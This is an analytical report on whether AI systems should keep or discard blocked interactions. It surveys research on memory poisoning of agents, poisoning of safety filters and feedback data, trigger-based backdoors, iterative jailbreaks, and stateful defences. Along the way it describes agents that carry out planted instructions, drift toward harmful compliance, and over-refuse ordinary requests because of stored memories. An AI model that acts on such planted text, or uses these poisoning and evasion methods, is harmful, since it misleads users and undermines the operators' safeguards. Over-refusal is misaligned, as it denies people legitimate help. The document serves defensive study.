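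It's also unclear how far the decline goes. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a 1% loss of safety per round, too small to notice, would compound to a 40% loss after 50 rounds. The experiments don't follow this calculation closely. Zhao and colleagues mostly saw harmful behaviour rise sharply at first and then level off. In their longest run, of more than 800 tasks, the rate rose from about 52% to just over 55%.

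One bad experience can affect an agent more than a slow drift. In a simulation by Shao and colleagues, a customer service agent behaved steadily for dozens of rounds, then received a high rating for giving a refund to a customer with an unreasonable demand. Its memory now linked refunds with good ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed. The travel agent had the same problem, but here it came from a stored memory and took one rating instead of many updates. The simulation measured safety with only ten test questions, so the timing could be partly due to chance.

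### When the memory includes refusals

These agents remembered only ordinary work, so a simple remedy might be to let them remember their refusals too. Zhao and colleagues tested this by mixing 50 harmful tasks in with the harmless ones and controlling what the agent stored about the harmful ones. Some agents stored only refusals, some stored only the harmful tasks they had carried out, and some stored both.

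Agents that remembered carrying out harmful tasks became steadily more willing to do so. Memories of refusals limited this increase, but agents with those memories also completed fewer harmless tasks. In the household tests, agents with both kinds of memory were between the other two groups in safety and usefulness. The same pattern appeared with all four models. The paper reports these results as curves without exact figures, so the size of the trade-off is hard to state.

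For agents like these, discarding every refusal leaves a memory of only the tasks they carried out. Storing every refusal also has drawbacks. It might help to store the reason for a refusal along with the harmless version of the request that the agent should accept, as Xue and colleagues did in training, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test memories of that kind.

None of these experiments involved a personal assistant that serves one person for months, where remembering a refusal also means remembering something about the user. Suppose an assistant refuses a question about lethal doses of a painkiller and records that the user asked. That record might help it recognise a week later that the user is in danger. But if the user was researching a crime novel, the record might make the assistant suspicious when they ask how much cough medicine to give a child. The tests above would miss this kind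 of over-refusal because they measure how an agent treats requests in general, not how it treats one person.

A personal assistant's memory could also gradually weaken its refusals. RLHI builds its persona from the user's messages alone, summarizing in up to five points how that person likes the assistant to respond. If someone complains whenever the assistant refuses, the persona could record that they prefer direct answers without objections, and the assistant would read this at the start of every later conversation. The summary would leave out the refusals and the reasons for them. Jin and colleagues found that personas made answers fit users better, but they didn't measure how personas affected refusals.

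How quickly ratings would reduce an assistant's refusals depends on how people rate them. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health, describes people's experience of refusals in practice as underexamined. The ratings in the travel example were guesses, but a company that collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down data could replace them with real ones. Reviewers would need to judge a sample of refusals as right or wrong, and the company could then compare users' ratings of the two groups. If users rate correct refusals as badly as wrongful ones, the model can't learn from their ratings which refusals to keep.

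## Can attackers teach a system through interactions it blocks?

A blocked attacker still chooses some of what a system learns if the system stores the blocked text or trains on it. Most attackers can also try again easily, so they can supply as many blocked interactions as they like.

In the travel example, the fraudster could harm the company in three ways:

- The filter blocks the page with the hidden instructions, but the company saves the page's text in the agent's memory. A later session retrieves the false support number without the filter's verdict.
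- The filter blocks the page, and the company adds it to the filter's training set as an example of an attack. The fraudster has filled the page with phrases that real customers use, such as "cancelled flight", so the retrained filter starts blocking customers.
- The fraudster publishes a plain page that lists the number and contains no instructions. The filter finds nothing to block, and the agent remembers the number as a fact.

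If the company keeps blocked interactions out of both memory and training, the page with hidden instructions can't do either kind of damage. The rule doesn't protect against the plain page, because the filter never blocked it.

### Planted text in an agent's memory

The main experiments on memory poisoning measured what happens once planted text is in persistent memory, however it got there. They did not start with blocked text, but a blocked page that the company saved without the filter's verdict would be in the same position.

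In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 3,240 attacks hidden in material that agents read, such as emails, documents and web pages. They ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. After each session, they checked whether the planted content was in the agent's memory. If it was, they made a related request in a new session and checked whether the content changed what the agent did.

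On average across attack types, OpenClaw stored the planted content 34% of the time, and 17% of the stored entries affected the later session. For Hermes, the figures were 67% and 65%. The whole attack succeeded about 5% of the time against OpenClaw and 43% against Hermes, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each attack type and then averaging.

Both agents used the same language model, so the gap probably comes from how they handle memory. Hermes saves more readily than OpenClaw and loads its saved memory into every new session, which helps it retain useful information but also malicious content. OpenClaw checks its memory only when the model runs a search.

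Some of this saving happens without anyone deciding to keep a particular text. When a conversation grows too long, an agent may summarise it and save the summary, and the instructions for summarising usually don't separate trusted text from untrusted text. Attacks on this step reached OpenClaw's memory 45% of the time and Hermes's 85% of the time. If an application leaves a blocked message in the conversation, as Cursor did, the message could reach persistent memory in the same way.

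The rates could differ in a working system. Dash and colleagues tested only one model. For email and web browsing, they placed the planted text, labelled as untrusted, next to the user's request instead of having the agent fetch it.

### Stored even when the agent ignores it

In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems. They had an agent work through 93 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and planted one instruction in something the agent read during the first task. The table shows, for GPT-5.6 Luna, how often the instruction got into memory and how often the agent carried it out. "Later" means in at least one later task. For the last column, a second model revised the planted text to suit each memory system.

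| Memory system | Stored | Carried out at once | Carried out later | Carried out later, revised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 25% | 46% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 23% | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 24% | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 21% | 15% | 40% |
| Memora | 98% | 23% | 39% | 67% |

Four of the systems stored nearly every planted instruction, although the agent carried out only about a quarter of them at the time. The session record includes whatever the agent's tools returned, so an instruction can enter memory even if the agent ignores it.

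A rule that excludes blocked interactions misses an attacker's instruction when the agent ignores it and continues the user's task. No filter has blocked anything, and the model hasn't refused the user. The session looks like an ordinary success, so the rule lets it into memory with the instruction included.

Anyone who monitors only the session in which the text arrives may also miss most of these attacks. With Graphiti, the agent carried out the revised instruction immediately in only 4% of runs, but did so later in 30%.

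The outcome depends on retrieval as well as storage. Graphiti stored almost everything but retrieved poison in only a third of later tasks. In one run the researchers inspected, Graphiti held an exact copy of the planted text, but its search returned short facts that left the text out. Mem0 often lost the instruction at the storage stage, probably because it uses a language model to extract facts from each session and discards the rest.

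Agents often copied the planted text into new entries. With the revised text, agents retrieved one of these copies in 37% to 63% of the later tasks where they retrieved poison.

### How ordinary memories weaken an attack

The agent's memory was empty at the start of those runs. An agent that has worked for months has many ordinary records, which can be retrieved instead of the planted ones.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested how much this competition matters. They repeated an attack called MINJA, in which an ordinary user plants false records in a memory that all of an agent's users share. Its developers had reported success rates above 70% on most datasets. In the retest, the agent answered questions about hospital patients, and the planted records were meant to make it return one patient's data when someone asked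 about another.

| Model | Empty memory | Six legitimate records, three retrieved | Six legitimate records, ten retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 7% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 0% | 27% |

Six legitimate records were enough to stop nearly all of the attacks. The attacks regained about half of their lost success when the agent retrieved ten records for each question instead of three, because it was then more likely to retrieve the planted ones. The attacker also sent four planted messages instead of two in the ten-record runs, but the extra messages made little difference when the agent retrieved only three records.

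The Llama agent accepted the planted records almost every time, even when the attack's success rate was zero. The legitimate records kept the planted ones from affecting the answer but didn't keep them out of memory, so a later change to the retrieval settings could make the attack succeed.

Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be much harder to poison, but that may not follow. Two of their six records were about the patient under attack, and a million records about other people might not compete with a planted record about that patient. A patient who arrived yesterday would have no earlier records to protect them. Similarly, the travel agent would be most exposed on an airline that few customers had asked about. The researchers also tested only one pair of patients and one question, though with 50 wordings of the attack.

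In a larger test, Yang and colleagues loaded each memory with about 50 ordinary conversations before the tasks began. In all five systems, the poison affected a smaller share of later tasks than it did without the conversations. It affected none with Letta and 5% with Memora, but 45% of the Memora runs included at least one affected task.

Both experiments suggest that attack rates measured on an empty memory overstate the rates for an agent in regular use. Their results differ on how much protection ordinary records give, partly because the researchers counted different things. The 45% figure is more relevant for a fraudster who needs only one customer to call a false number.

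### When harmless words become signs of an attack

Suppose the company uses blocked pages, labelled as attacks, only to train the filter. The labels would be correct, but the attacker wrote the pages, and the filter learns from their text too.

This problem is older than language models. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied SpamBayes, a filter that learned from messages labelled as spam or legitimate. They considered an attacker who wanted the filter to start rejecting legitimate mail, and assumed that all the attacker's messages would be correctly labelled as spam in the training data.

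SpamBayes gave each word a score:

score = (a / S) / (a / S + b / H)

S is the number of spam messages in the training data, and a is the number of those that contain the word. H and b are the same counts for legitimate messages. A score near 1 suggests spam, and a score near 0 suggests legitimate mail. The filter smoothed the scores, then combined those of the most informative words in a message.

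In an invented example, the training data contains 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and the word "itinerary" appears in 100 of the legitimate ones and 10 of the spam ones. Its score is 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.02), or about 0.09, so the word is a good sign that a message is legitimate. An attacker then sends 101 spam messages that all contain it. After the filter trains on them, the word appears in 111 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to about 0.52. The word no longer helps a real itinerary reach the inbox, and if the scores of most other words in that itinerary have risen too, the filter may treat it as spam.

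In experiments, 101 attack messages in a training set of about 10,000 made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. An attacker could also target one message, such as a rival company's bid for a contract. In tests on 20 target messages, an attacker who used 300 attack messages and correctly guessed only 30% of the target's words changed the filter's classification of the target 60% of the time.

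The 1% figure understates the size of the broad attack because the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail. The targeted attack needs far fewer words and is harder to detect. A check that measured how each new message affected the filter's accuracy identified every message in the broad attack but couldn't tell the targeted ones from ordinary spam.

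### The same mistake in a modern filter

Many of today's safety filters are language models and don't score words one at a time. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that these filters can still learn that a harmless feature signals an attack.

Rapid Response is a method for updating a filter soon after a new jailbreak appears. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. When a company finds one that got past its filter, a language model writes variations of it, and the company trains the filter on these variations and harmless conversations. According to Huang and colleagues, Anthropic uses this method in its safeguards.

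The researchers gave the attacker control over a few of the jailbreaks, but not over the harmless conversations or the labels. Eighteen planted jailbreaks were enough for poison to make up 1% of the 6,000 training examples. The filter, Meta's Llama Guard 4, then wrongly blocked:

- 98% of harmless questions about professional law
- every harmless multiple-choice question, whatever its subject
- 95% of harmless questions that mentioned ChatGPT, but fewer than 12% of those that mentioned Claude or Gemini.

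Each result comes from a separate attack with its own target. An unpoisoned filter blocked almost none of the multiple-choice or law questions.

A company is less likely to notice an attack on a narrow target, because a filter that blocks nearly every legal question could still score well on a test made up mostly of other subjects. If the company does notice a rise in wrongful blocks, it might make the whole filter less strict, which would let more real attacks through. Nelson and colleagues expected email users to react similarly, by turning off a spam filter that kept hiding their mail.

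Huang and colleagues found that an attacker who can add only examples labelled "unsafe" can make a filter too lenient as well as too strict. In another version of the attack, the filter learned to treat a topic of the attacker's choice as a sign of safety. It then missed 87% of harmful requests to which the researchers had added references to Harry Potter, compared with 6% for an unpoisoned filter. The miss rate reached 96% with some other topics.

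A safety memory may be less vulnerable to this than a filter's weights. In *Membrane*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) poisoned a memory that stores each attack alongside a similar harmless request, and the success rate of attacks changed by less than one percentage point.

Discarding blocked interactions would protect a filter that trains on its own blocks, but it would not have stopped the attack on Rapid Response, which learns from jailbreaks that got through and were discovered later. To prevent that attack too, a company would have to exclude every attacker-written example from training, including the attacks most useful for training its filter. Less drastic defences exist, and one cut wrongful blocks on legal questions from 98% to zero, although Huang and colleagues expect stronger attacks to get around it.

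### Poison that looks like ordinary information

Dash and colleagues also tested whether four filters built to detect planted instructions could protect an agent's memory. The most accurate, PromptArmor, caught 84% of the attacks that contained telltale signs, such as an explicit command to remember something, but only 43% of those written to look like ordinary facts or records of past work. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts.

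These rates imply that about 60 in every 100 attacks in the test had telltale signs and 40 did not. PromptArmor would miss about 9 of the 60 and 23 of the 40. Attacks without telltale signs were therefore about 40% of all attacks but about 70% of those that got through. If a company discards whatever PromptArmor blocks, most of the attacks left in its data will be the kind the filter misses most often.

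Adapting PromptArmor to memory attacks slightly lowered its overall detection rate, from 68% to 62%. Dash and colleagues conclude that the problem is where the filter checks for attacks. A false company procedure can read exactly like a real one, so the text alone may not be enough to tell them apart.

How often such text gets into memory depends on the agent. False facts that looked worth saving entered Hermes's memory in 64.5% of attempts and OpenClaw's in 8.3%. OpenClaw was much more cautious about what it saved, and that caution may protect against this kind of attack more than a better filter would.

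Businesses are already trying to plant favourable entries in assistants' memories. Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. Some of these requests also tell the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that it had found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in industries that included health and finance, when it reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days.

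All 31 were real businesses, not criminal groups, and one sold security products. Free software for adding such buttons was available, and its makers marketed it as a way to appear in more AI answers.

The text reaches the assistant as though the user had typed it. A filter that checks only web pages and other tool responses, like the one in the travel example, would not inspect it. A filter on user input would inspect it but would have difficulty distinguishing it from a legitimate request, because people do ask their assistants to remember sources they like. Someone who wanted an assistant to favour a recipe site might type almost the same words.

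Microsoft counted companies' attempts to influence AI assistants' memories, but not how many succeeded. It said that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour reported earlier no longer occurred in its own Copilot assistant.

### Votes that change a model for everyone

An attacker can poison the main model's training data without access to the company's systems. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that ordinary votes on a model's answers can be enough.

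Their attacker could write prompts and vote answers up or down, as any user can, but could not write the answers. The attacker used prompts that made the model give a false answer some of the time, then upvoted that answer when it appeared. The researchers trained a small open model, Zephyr-7B, on 2,000 rated examples. The attacker supplied 10% of these, and the rest came from an ordinary collection of feedback.

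The researchers then asked the model questions without the attacker's prompts. When it had to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, it chose the false one 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack, up from 5% before training. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. In open-ended programming tasks, 60% of the model's answers left out a security check that the attacker had voted against.

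The model's score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a company that relied on such tests would not notice the attack. A safety filter would also have little reason to intervene, because a conversation about an imaginary animal is harmless and so is a vote. If the filter blocked nothing, a policy on blocked interactions would not apply.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to state a false fact in its own words. With 2,000 examples, the model went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the financial news. Even when the attacker supplied half of 10,000 examples, only 16% of the answers were false. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does, such as writing careless code, than to teach it a new fact.

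If so, the fraudster would struggle to make the travel agent produce a false phone number from nothing. Votes might still influence its choice between two numbers it had found on the web.

The training method also mattered. Models trained with a second common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), picked the false choice only 11% of the time and gave false open-ended answers 5% of the time. The researchers worked with small open models and could not test the safeguards that companies apply to user feedback.

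### Why honest users may not dilute the poison

In several experiments, the success of a poisoning attack has depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Honest feedback from millions of users may therefore not offset poisoned feedback from a few attackers.

Hillel and colleagues found this with votes. When they mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. They suggest this happens because the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback covers many unrelated subjects and doesn't counteract them.

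Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and gave the larger models proportionally more text. The planted documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase, called a trigger. At every model size, 250 planted documents were enough to do this, but 100 were not. For the largest model, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data.

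Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. The two assumptions lead to very different estimates of what an attacker needs:

| Training examples | Needed if 0.1% of the data must be poisoned | Needed if 250 examples are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 250 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 250 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 250 |

If an attack's success depends on the number of malicious examples rather than their share of the data, a large company gets little protection from its size. It also collects data from more people, which gives attackers more opportunities to contribute.

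Training from scratch uses text from the web, so it isn't a close match for learning from users. Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. The poisoned examples trained the model to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference for Llama 3.1 8B, and the pattern was the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The figure of 250 comes from the gibberish attack, and other behaviours may need more examples or fewer.

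When Souly and colleagues kept training a poisoned model on clean text, the attack slowly weakened. They did not test whether it would survive the full safety training a company gives a model before release.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how later training affects poisoned models. They first trained four models with up to 8 billion parameters on ordinary instructions and examples of refusals. Poisoning 2% of the refusals made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained a trigger. The researchers then trained the models on people's preferences between answers. When this preference data was clean, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero.

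But the clean training had only made the poison inactive. When the attacker poisoned 0.5% of the refusals and about 1% of the preferences, the success rate came close to 100%. In another version, the preferences trained a reward model instead. Poisoning only the refusals achieved little, as did poisoning only the preferences, even at 5%, but poisoning both worked. A company that tested each stage separately would have judged both attacks harmless.

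A system that keeps learning from its users goes through many rounds of training. The honest data in each round might suppress the poison from earlier rounds, but each round also gives the attacker another chance to add more. These experiments covered two or three stages, so they don't show which effect would be stronger over dozens of rounds.

If the count matters more than the share, it is possible to estimate what a company gains by discarding blocked interactions. Suppose an attack needs k poisoned examples to reach the training data, and a filter blocks a fraction b of the attacker's attempts. The attacker then has to make about

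k / (1 − b)

attempts. With k = 250 and a filter that blocks 90%, that is 2,500 attempts. With a filter that blocks 42.5%, which was PromptArmor's rate for ordinary-looking memory attacks, it is about 435. The formula assumes that the examples that get through work as well as the ones the filter blocked, and that the attacker learns nothing from each block. An attacker who did learn would need fewer attempts.

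Discarding blocked interactions therefore means an attacker needs more attempts, but it doesn't prevent this kind of poisoning. The extra attempts could also expose the attacker. In the first case, the filter would block 2,250 attempts with the same aim, and an analyst could spot the pattern if the company had kept a record of them.

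## What is lost when blocked attacks are thrown away?

A record of those 2,250 blocked attempts would be useful in two places: the log that analysts read and the safety filter. A blocked attempt can contain several kinds of evidence:

- the wording, which a filter can learn to recognise
- the target, such as the false number that the fraudster wants customers to call
- the sequence of retries, which shows how the attacker changed the wording after each block
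- the account behind the attempt, which may have sent other requests that nobody noticed.

The account is good evidence of who was responsible only if the user is the attacker. In the travel example, the user is the customer, so the page's address is better evidence.

### Repeated attempts

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of slightly different versions of the same prompt until one succeeds. Such an attack is visible only across many requests, which is one reason the company gives for temporarily storing what customers send to its most capable models.

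Suppose a filter has a 99% chance of blocking each variation of an attack, independently of the others. An attacker who sends 300 variations has a 95% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). An attacker who stops at the first success will send 100 requests on average, of which the filter blocks 99. If the company deletes those 99, its only record of the attack is the one request that the filter labelled harmless.

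More sophisticated attackers learn from each block. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani et al., 2026) tested two automated attacks whose only feedback is whether the filter blocked each request. One, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, could send up to 250,000 requests for each harmful goal. Against a filter that checked each request separately, it succeeded for 77% of the 35 goals. The other, PAIR, uses a language model to rewrite the prompt and succeeded for 80%.

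The researchers then added a defence that stores earlier requests. It converts each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar requests from any user. Once a group has five requests, a second language model reads a sample of them, starting with those the filter blocked. If that model classifies the group as an attack, the defence blocks every later request that falls into it. The success rates fell to 0% for Boundary Point Jailbreaking and 9% for PAIR.

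The groups also included requests that got through, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of the blocked ones. But if a filter blocks nearly all of an attack, deleting the blocked requests leaves very little to group.

The defence blocked 3.5% of harmless requests, ten times as many as the filter alone. Attackers who adapted to it could still beat it.

Evidence from one account may not be enough to identify an attack. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built an earlier version of this defence to catch attackers who split a hacking task among many accounts so that each part looks harmless (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, 2026). Six testers attacked it for two months, making more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. The monitor unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks too, because the testers reused variations of the same attack under different IDs. It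 flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions.

The benefit was moderate in simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. The monitor detected 66% of the split-up attacks, compared with 55% for a monitor that judged each conversation alone, when both wrongly refused something in about 1.5% of harmless conversations. Brown and colleagues found that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, and a large AI company probably has far more harmless traffic than they simulated.

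Keeping evidence also had a drawback in testing. In an early version, ambiguous examples stayed in the monitor's memory too long and caused many wrongful blocks.

### How fixed detectors age

Blocked attempts can also help a filter keep up as attackers change their methods. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak detector becomes outdated without updates.

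The researchers assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. The harmless requests came from a collection of real chatbot conversations. Most of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people shared reusable jailbreaks and voted on them. The votes did not show how often people used each jailbreak, so the researchers simulated usage. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks at random, sometimes favouring those with the most votes and sometimes those gaining votes fastest. They attached a harmful question to each.

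The researchers trained a small language model on the first month of data to distinguish jailbreaks from harmless requests, then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

They also tested a detector that retrains itself every week:

1. People label the first month of requests, and the researchers train the detector on them.
2. For the next week, the detector labels each new request as a jailbreak or harmless.
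3. The software adds these requests to the training data and treats the detector's labels as correct.
4. The researchers retrain the detector on all the data so far and use the new version for the following week.

The table shows the share of jailbreaks that each detector missed over the whole period, at two settings of its strictness.

| Detector | Missed when 1% of harmless requests are wrongly blocked | Missed when 0.1% are wrongly blocked |
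|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly with human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The detector's own labels worked as well as human ones because the jailbreaks changed slowly. A new jailbreak usually resembled earlier ones closely enough for the detector to label it correctly. Training on it then prepared the detector for the next small change.

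In use, this detector would block the requests it labels as jailbreaks. If the company deleted those requests, the only jailbreaks left to train it on would be those from the first month. The training data would still gain requests labelled harmless each week, including any jailbreaks the detector had missed, so retraining could make it more likely to miss similar ones.

Piet and colleagues tested a detector that retrained on only the half of each week's data it was least certain about. At the 1% setting, it missed 2.2% of jailbreaks, slightly more than the detector that never retrained. They did not test discarding blocked attacks, but many blocked attacks are clear cases, and clear cases seem to matter for retraining too.

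Self-training also needs enough human labels to start from. With one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at the 1% setting, compared with 2.0% for one that never retrained, probably because it was training on its own labeling errors.

The filter itself may not always need retraining. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) added a small layer that estimates when a safety filter's decisions are correct. In their tests, updating this layer repaired most of the damage from changing traffic, and they retrained the filter only when that failed.

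### Testing whether a suspected jailbreak works

Self-training fails when an attack looks nothing like earlier ones, because the detector labels it harmless and then learns from that label. Piet and colleagues therefore built a separate monitor that checks what a jailbreak does instead of how it is worded:

1. A moderation tool checks the model's answer. The monitor continues only if the answer was harmful.
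2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the question attached to it.
3. The monitor attaches the suspected jailbreak to ten other harmful questions, each about a different type of harm, and sends them to a small model that would normally refuse all ten.
4. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the monitor labels the request a jailbreak.

Asking about different types of harm helps rule out false alarms. If a long prompt makes the model ignore the new questions and keep answering the original one, all ten answers will contain the same type of harm.

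The monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests. It was less accurate than the self-trained detector on the 2023 jailbreaks, but did much better on two automated attack methods, GCG and AutoDAN, that were not in the training data. Of the attacks that produced harmful answers, the monitor caught 79% from GCG and 51% from AutoDAN, while the self-trained detector caught 14% and 10%.

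The monitor starts from a harmful answer, so it can't examine a request that a filter blocked before the model replied. A company that kept the text of these requests could run them through a test model that users can't access. That would show which blocked jailbreaks would have worked, and might help analysts find requests the filter blocked by mistake.

### Limits of the 2023 evidence

The self-training results may be too optimistic for today's attacks. Piet and colleagues included only human-written, single-message jailbreaks that worked with many different questions. About 3,000 of their 3,900 examples reused just 76 jailbreaks with different questions attached, which may have made new examples easier to recognise.

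They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or adapt to it. The automated attacks that Sabolić and colleagues tested do adapt, by searching for requests that the filter labels harmless. If a self-training detector labelled a successful attack harmless and then trained on it, the attack would also poison the detector's training data.

### Learning from attacks that got through

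A company could avoid this problem by learning from attacks that it discovers later. Rapid Response, the method that Huang and colleagues poisoned, works this way. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Rapid Response* as an alternative to building a filter that nobody can beat. They assumed that a company can identify successful jailbreaks after the model has answered, when there is time for a slower review.

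The main test started with one successful example of each of six types of jailbreak and generated up to 1,000 variations per type. Retraining the filter cut the success rate of further attacks of the same types by 99.6%, and that of modified versions by 93.6%. After retraining, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time without the generated variations, compared with 1.3% with them.

Peng and colleagues acknowledged that this approach may be inadequate where a single harmful answer could cause serious damage. A blocked attempt could provide a training example before anyone is harmed, although an attack the filter already recognises may be less useful for training it.

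Later systems have automated more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a system that retrains a filter when requests look unlike the filter's earlier training data. The filter learned to recognise new jailbreaks while forgetting little about familiar ones, but it needed more training for attacks written in Zulu or encoded in Base64.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results from real traffic at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Between April and June 2026, the company found 15 new threats that its filter didn't handle. An automated system successfully updated the filter for all but one, an attack in a language with little training data. In the six cases described in detail, each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. The same work had taken 40 to 90 hours by hand. Like the 2023 research, the system handled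 only single requests or single exchanges.

Each update began with a threat that the filter had let through, so Sangfor's method does not depend on a store of blocked attacks. But the original filter also wrongly blocked 67% of harmless requests framed as role-play, while catching 97% of the harmful ones. After the update, it wrongly blocked 2% and caught 98%. A company that deletes everything its filter blocks also deletes its real examples of wrongly blocked requests.

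*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tests a defense against attackers who adapt. A judge model reviews each completed task. If the agent did something harmful, another step turns the record into a general rule about what to check and how to respond. The software adds the most relevant rules to the agent's instructions in later tasks.

One set of attackers revised their prompts according to how the agent replied. With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, they succeeded 50% of the time against an undefended agent, 35.2% against the best fixed defence and 7.8% against the learned rules. The learned rules had a smaller advantage with Kimi K3, a stronger model, where the attackers succeeded 10.5% of the time against them and 13.9% against the best fixed defence.

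This system does not store interactions that the agent refused. Its results show that a defence can improve a great deal without them, but the system can write a rule only after an attack has succeeded.

*CAITLYN* (2026) tested a self-updating defence against attackers who knew its rules. Of 113 attacks that the defence had previously blocked, 50 contained fixed text that matched its rules, so attackers could not reword them to get through. Attackers got 38 rewritten attacks past the rules, but a further update quickly closed these gaps.

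Together, these experiments weaken the case for keeping every blocked attack as a training example. Much of the improvement seems to come from attacks that got through, but someone has to find them first. Blocked attempts can help with this, because a request that gets through after 99 blocked versions is much easier to notice than the same request on its own.

### How much of the benefit needs the text?

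A company could delete the text of blocked requests and keep something less revealing. The simplest option is to count blocks. A count for each account would expose someone who makes 300 attempts from one account, but not someone who spreads them across 300 accounts.

A company could also keep the scores its filter gives to requests. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a system that watches for changes in these scores. When the researchers introduced real jailbreaks into the traffic at a chosen point, the system detected the change in 17 of 20 tests. However, some attacks received scores as low as those of safe requests, and an analyst can't tell from the scores what the new attack is.

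Another option is to keep a fingerprint of each request, a short code that is difficult to turn back into the original. *Blacklight* (2020) used such fingerprints to protect image classifiers. Attackers had to send many nearly identical images, whose fingerprints matched. Fingerprints are less useful for text because, as Sabolić and colleagues point out, an attacker can reword a request freely without changing its meaning.

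Embeddings can match reworded requests. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) used them to detect harmful requests that attackers had split into harmless-looking parts. Without account information, the system detected more than 76% of the harmful goals and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. It does not look for retries after a block, but those should be easier to match because they resemble each other more closely than the parts of a split request do.

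A model's internal features can also show when a new kind of attack has appeared. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, compared the model's internal response to recent attacks with its response to known types. One version of their detector used only the 12 most recent prompts and recognised 46% of new types, while another used the whole history and recognised 65%.

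Detecting an attack is easier than training a filter to stop modified versions of it. Peng and colleagues compared a filter retrained on the text of jailbreaks with a simpler one trained only on their embeddings. Both improved, but the simpler filter lost more of its effectiveness when attackers modified their jailbreaks.

An experiment by Piet and colleagues suggests that features can be enough to retrain a detector if the labels are right. They retrained only a final layer, which used the features that the rest of the model produced. With human labels, the detector missed 0.1% of jailbreaks at the 1% setting, at least as good a result as retraining the whole model. With its own labels, it missed 4.4%, more than the 3.6% it missed without retraining. A company that keeps only features therefore needs reliable labels, but people can't check a label once the text is gone.

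Features also depend on the model that produced them, so if the company replaces that model, it needs the original text to calculate new features. Features don't remove every privacy concern either, because an embedding that groups requests by subject reveals something about the subject.

Summaries are a possible compromise because people can still read them. In a second version of their defence, Sabolić and colleagues had the judging model read short summaries of the requests in each group rather than the requests themselves. This version still stopped every standard Boundary Point Jailbreaking attack. But a summary can omit the unusual wording that made a jailbreak work, and a filter needs to learn that wording.

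A company could therefore keep embeddings of all blocked requests to detect repeated attempts, and keep the full text of a few from each group for analysts to check and for retraining. The travel company's filter needs only the text on the fraudster's page, so the company can keep the page and delete the customer's message about her cancelled flight.

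## Can a safety filter remember attacks without refusing harmless requests?

The travel company could describe the trick in a safety memory instead of retraining its filter on the fraudster's page. The filter would consult this memory, but the assistant would never read it.

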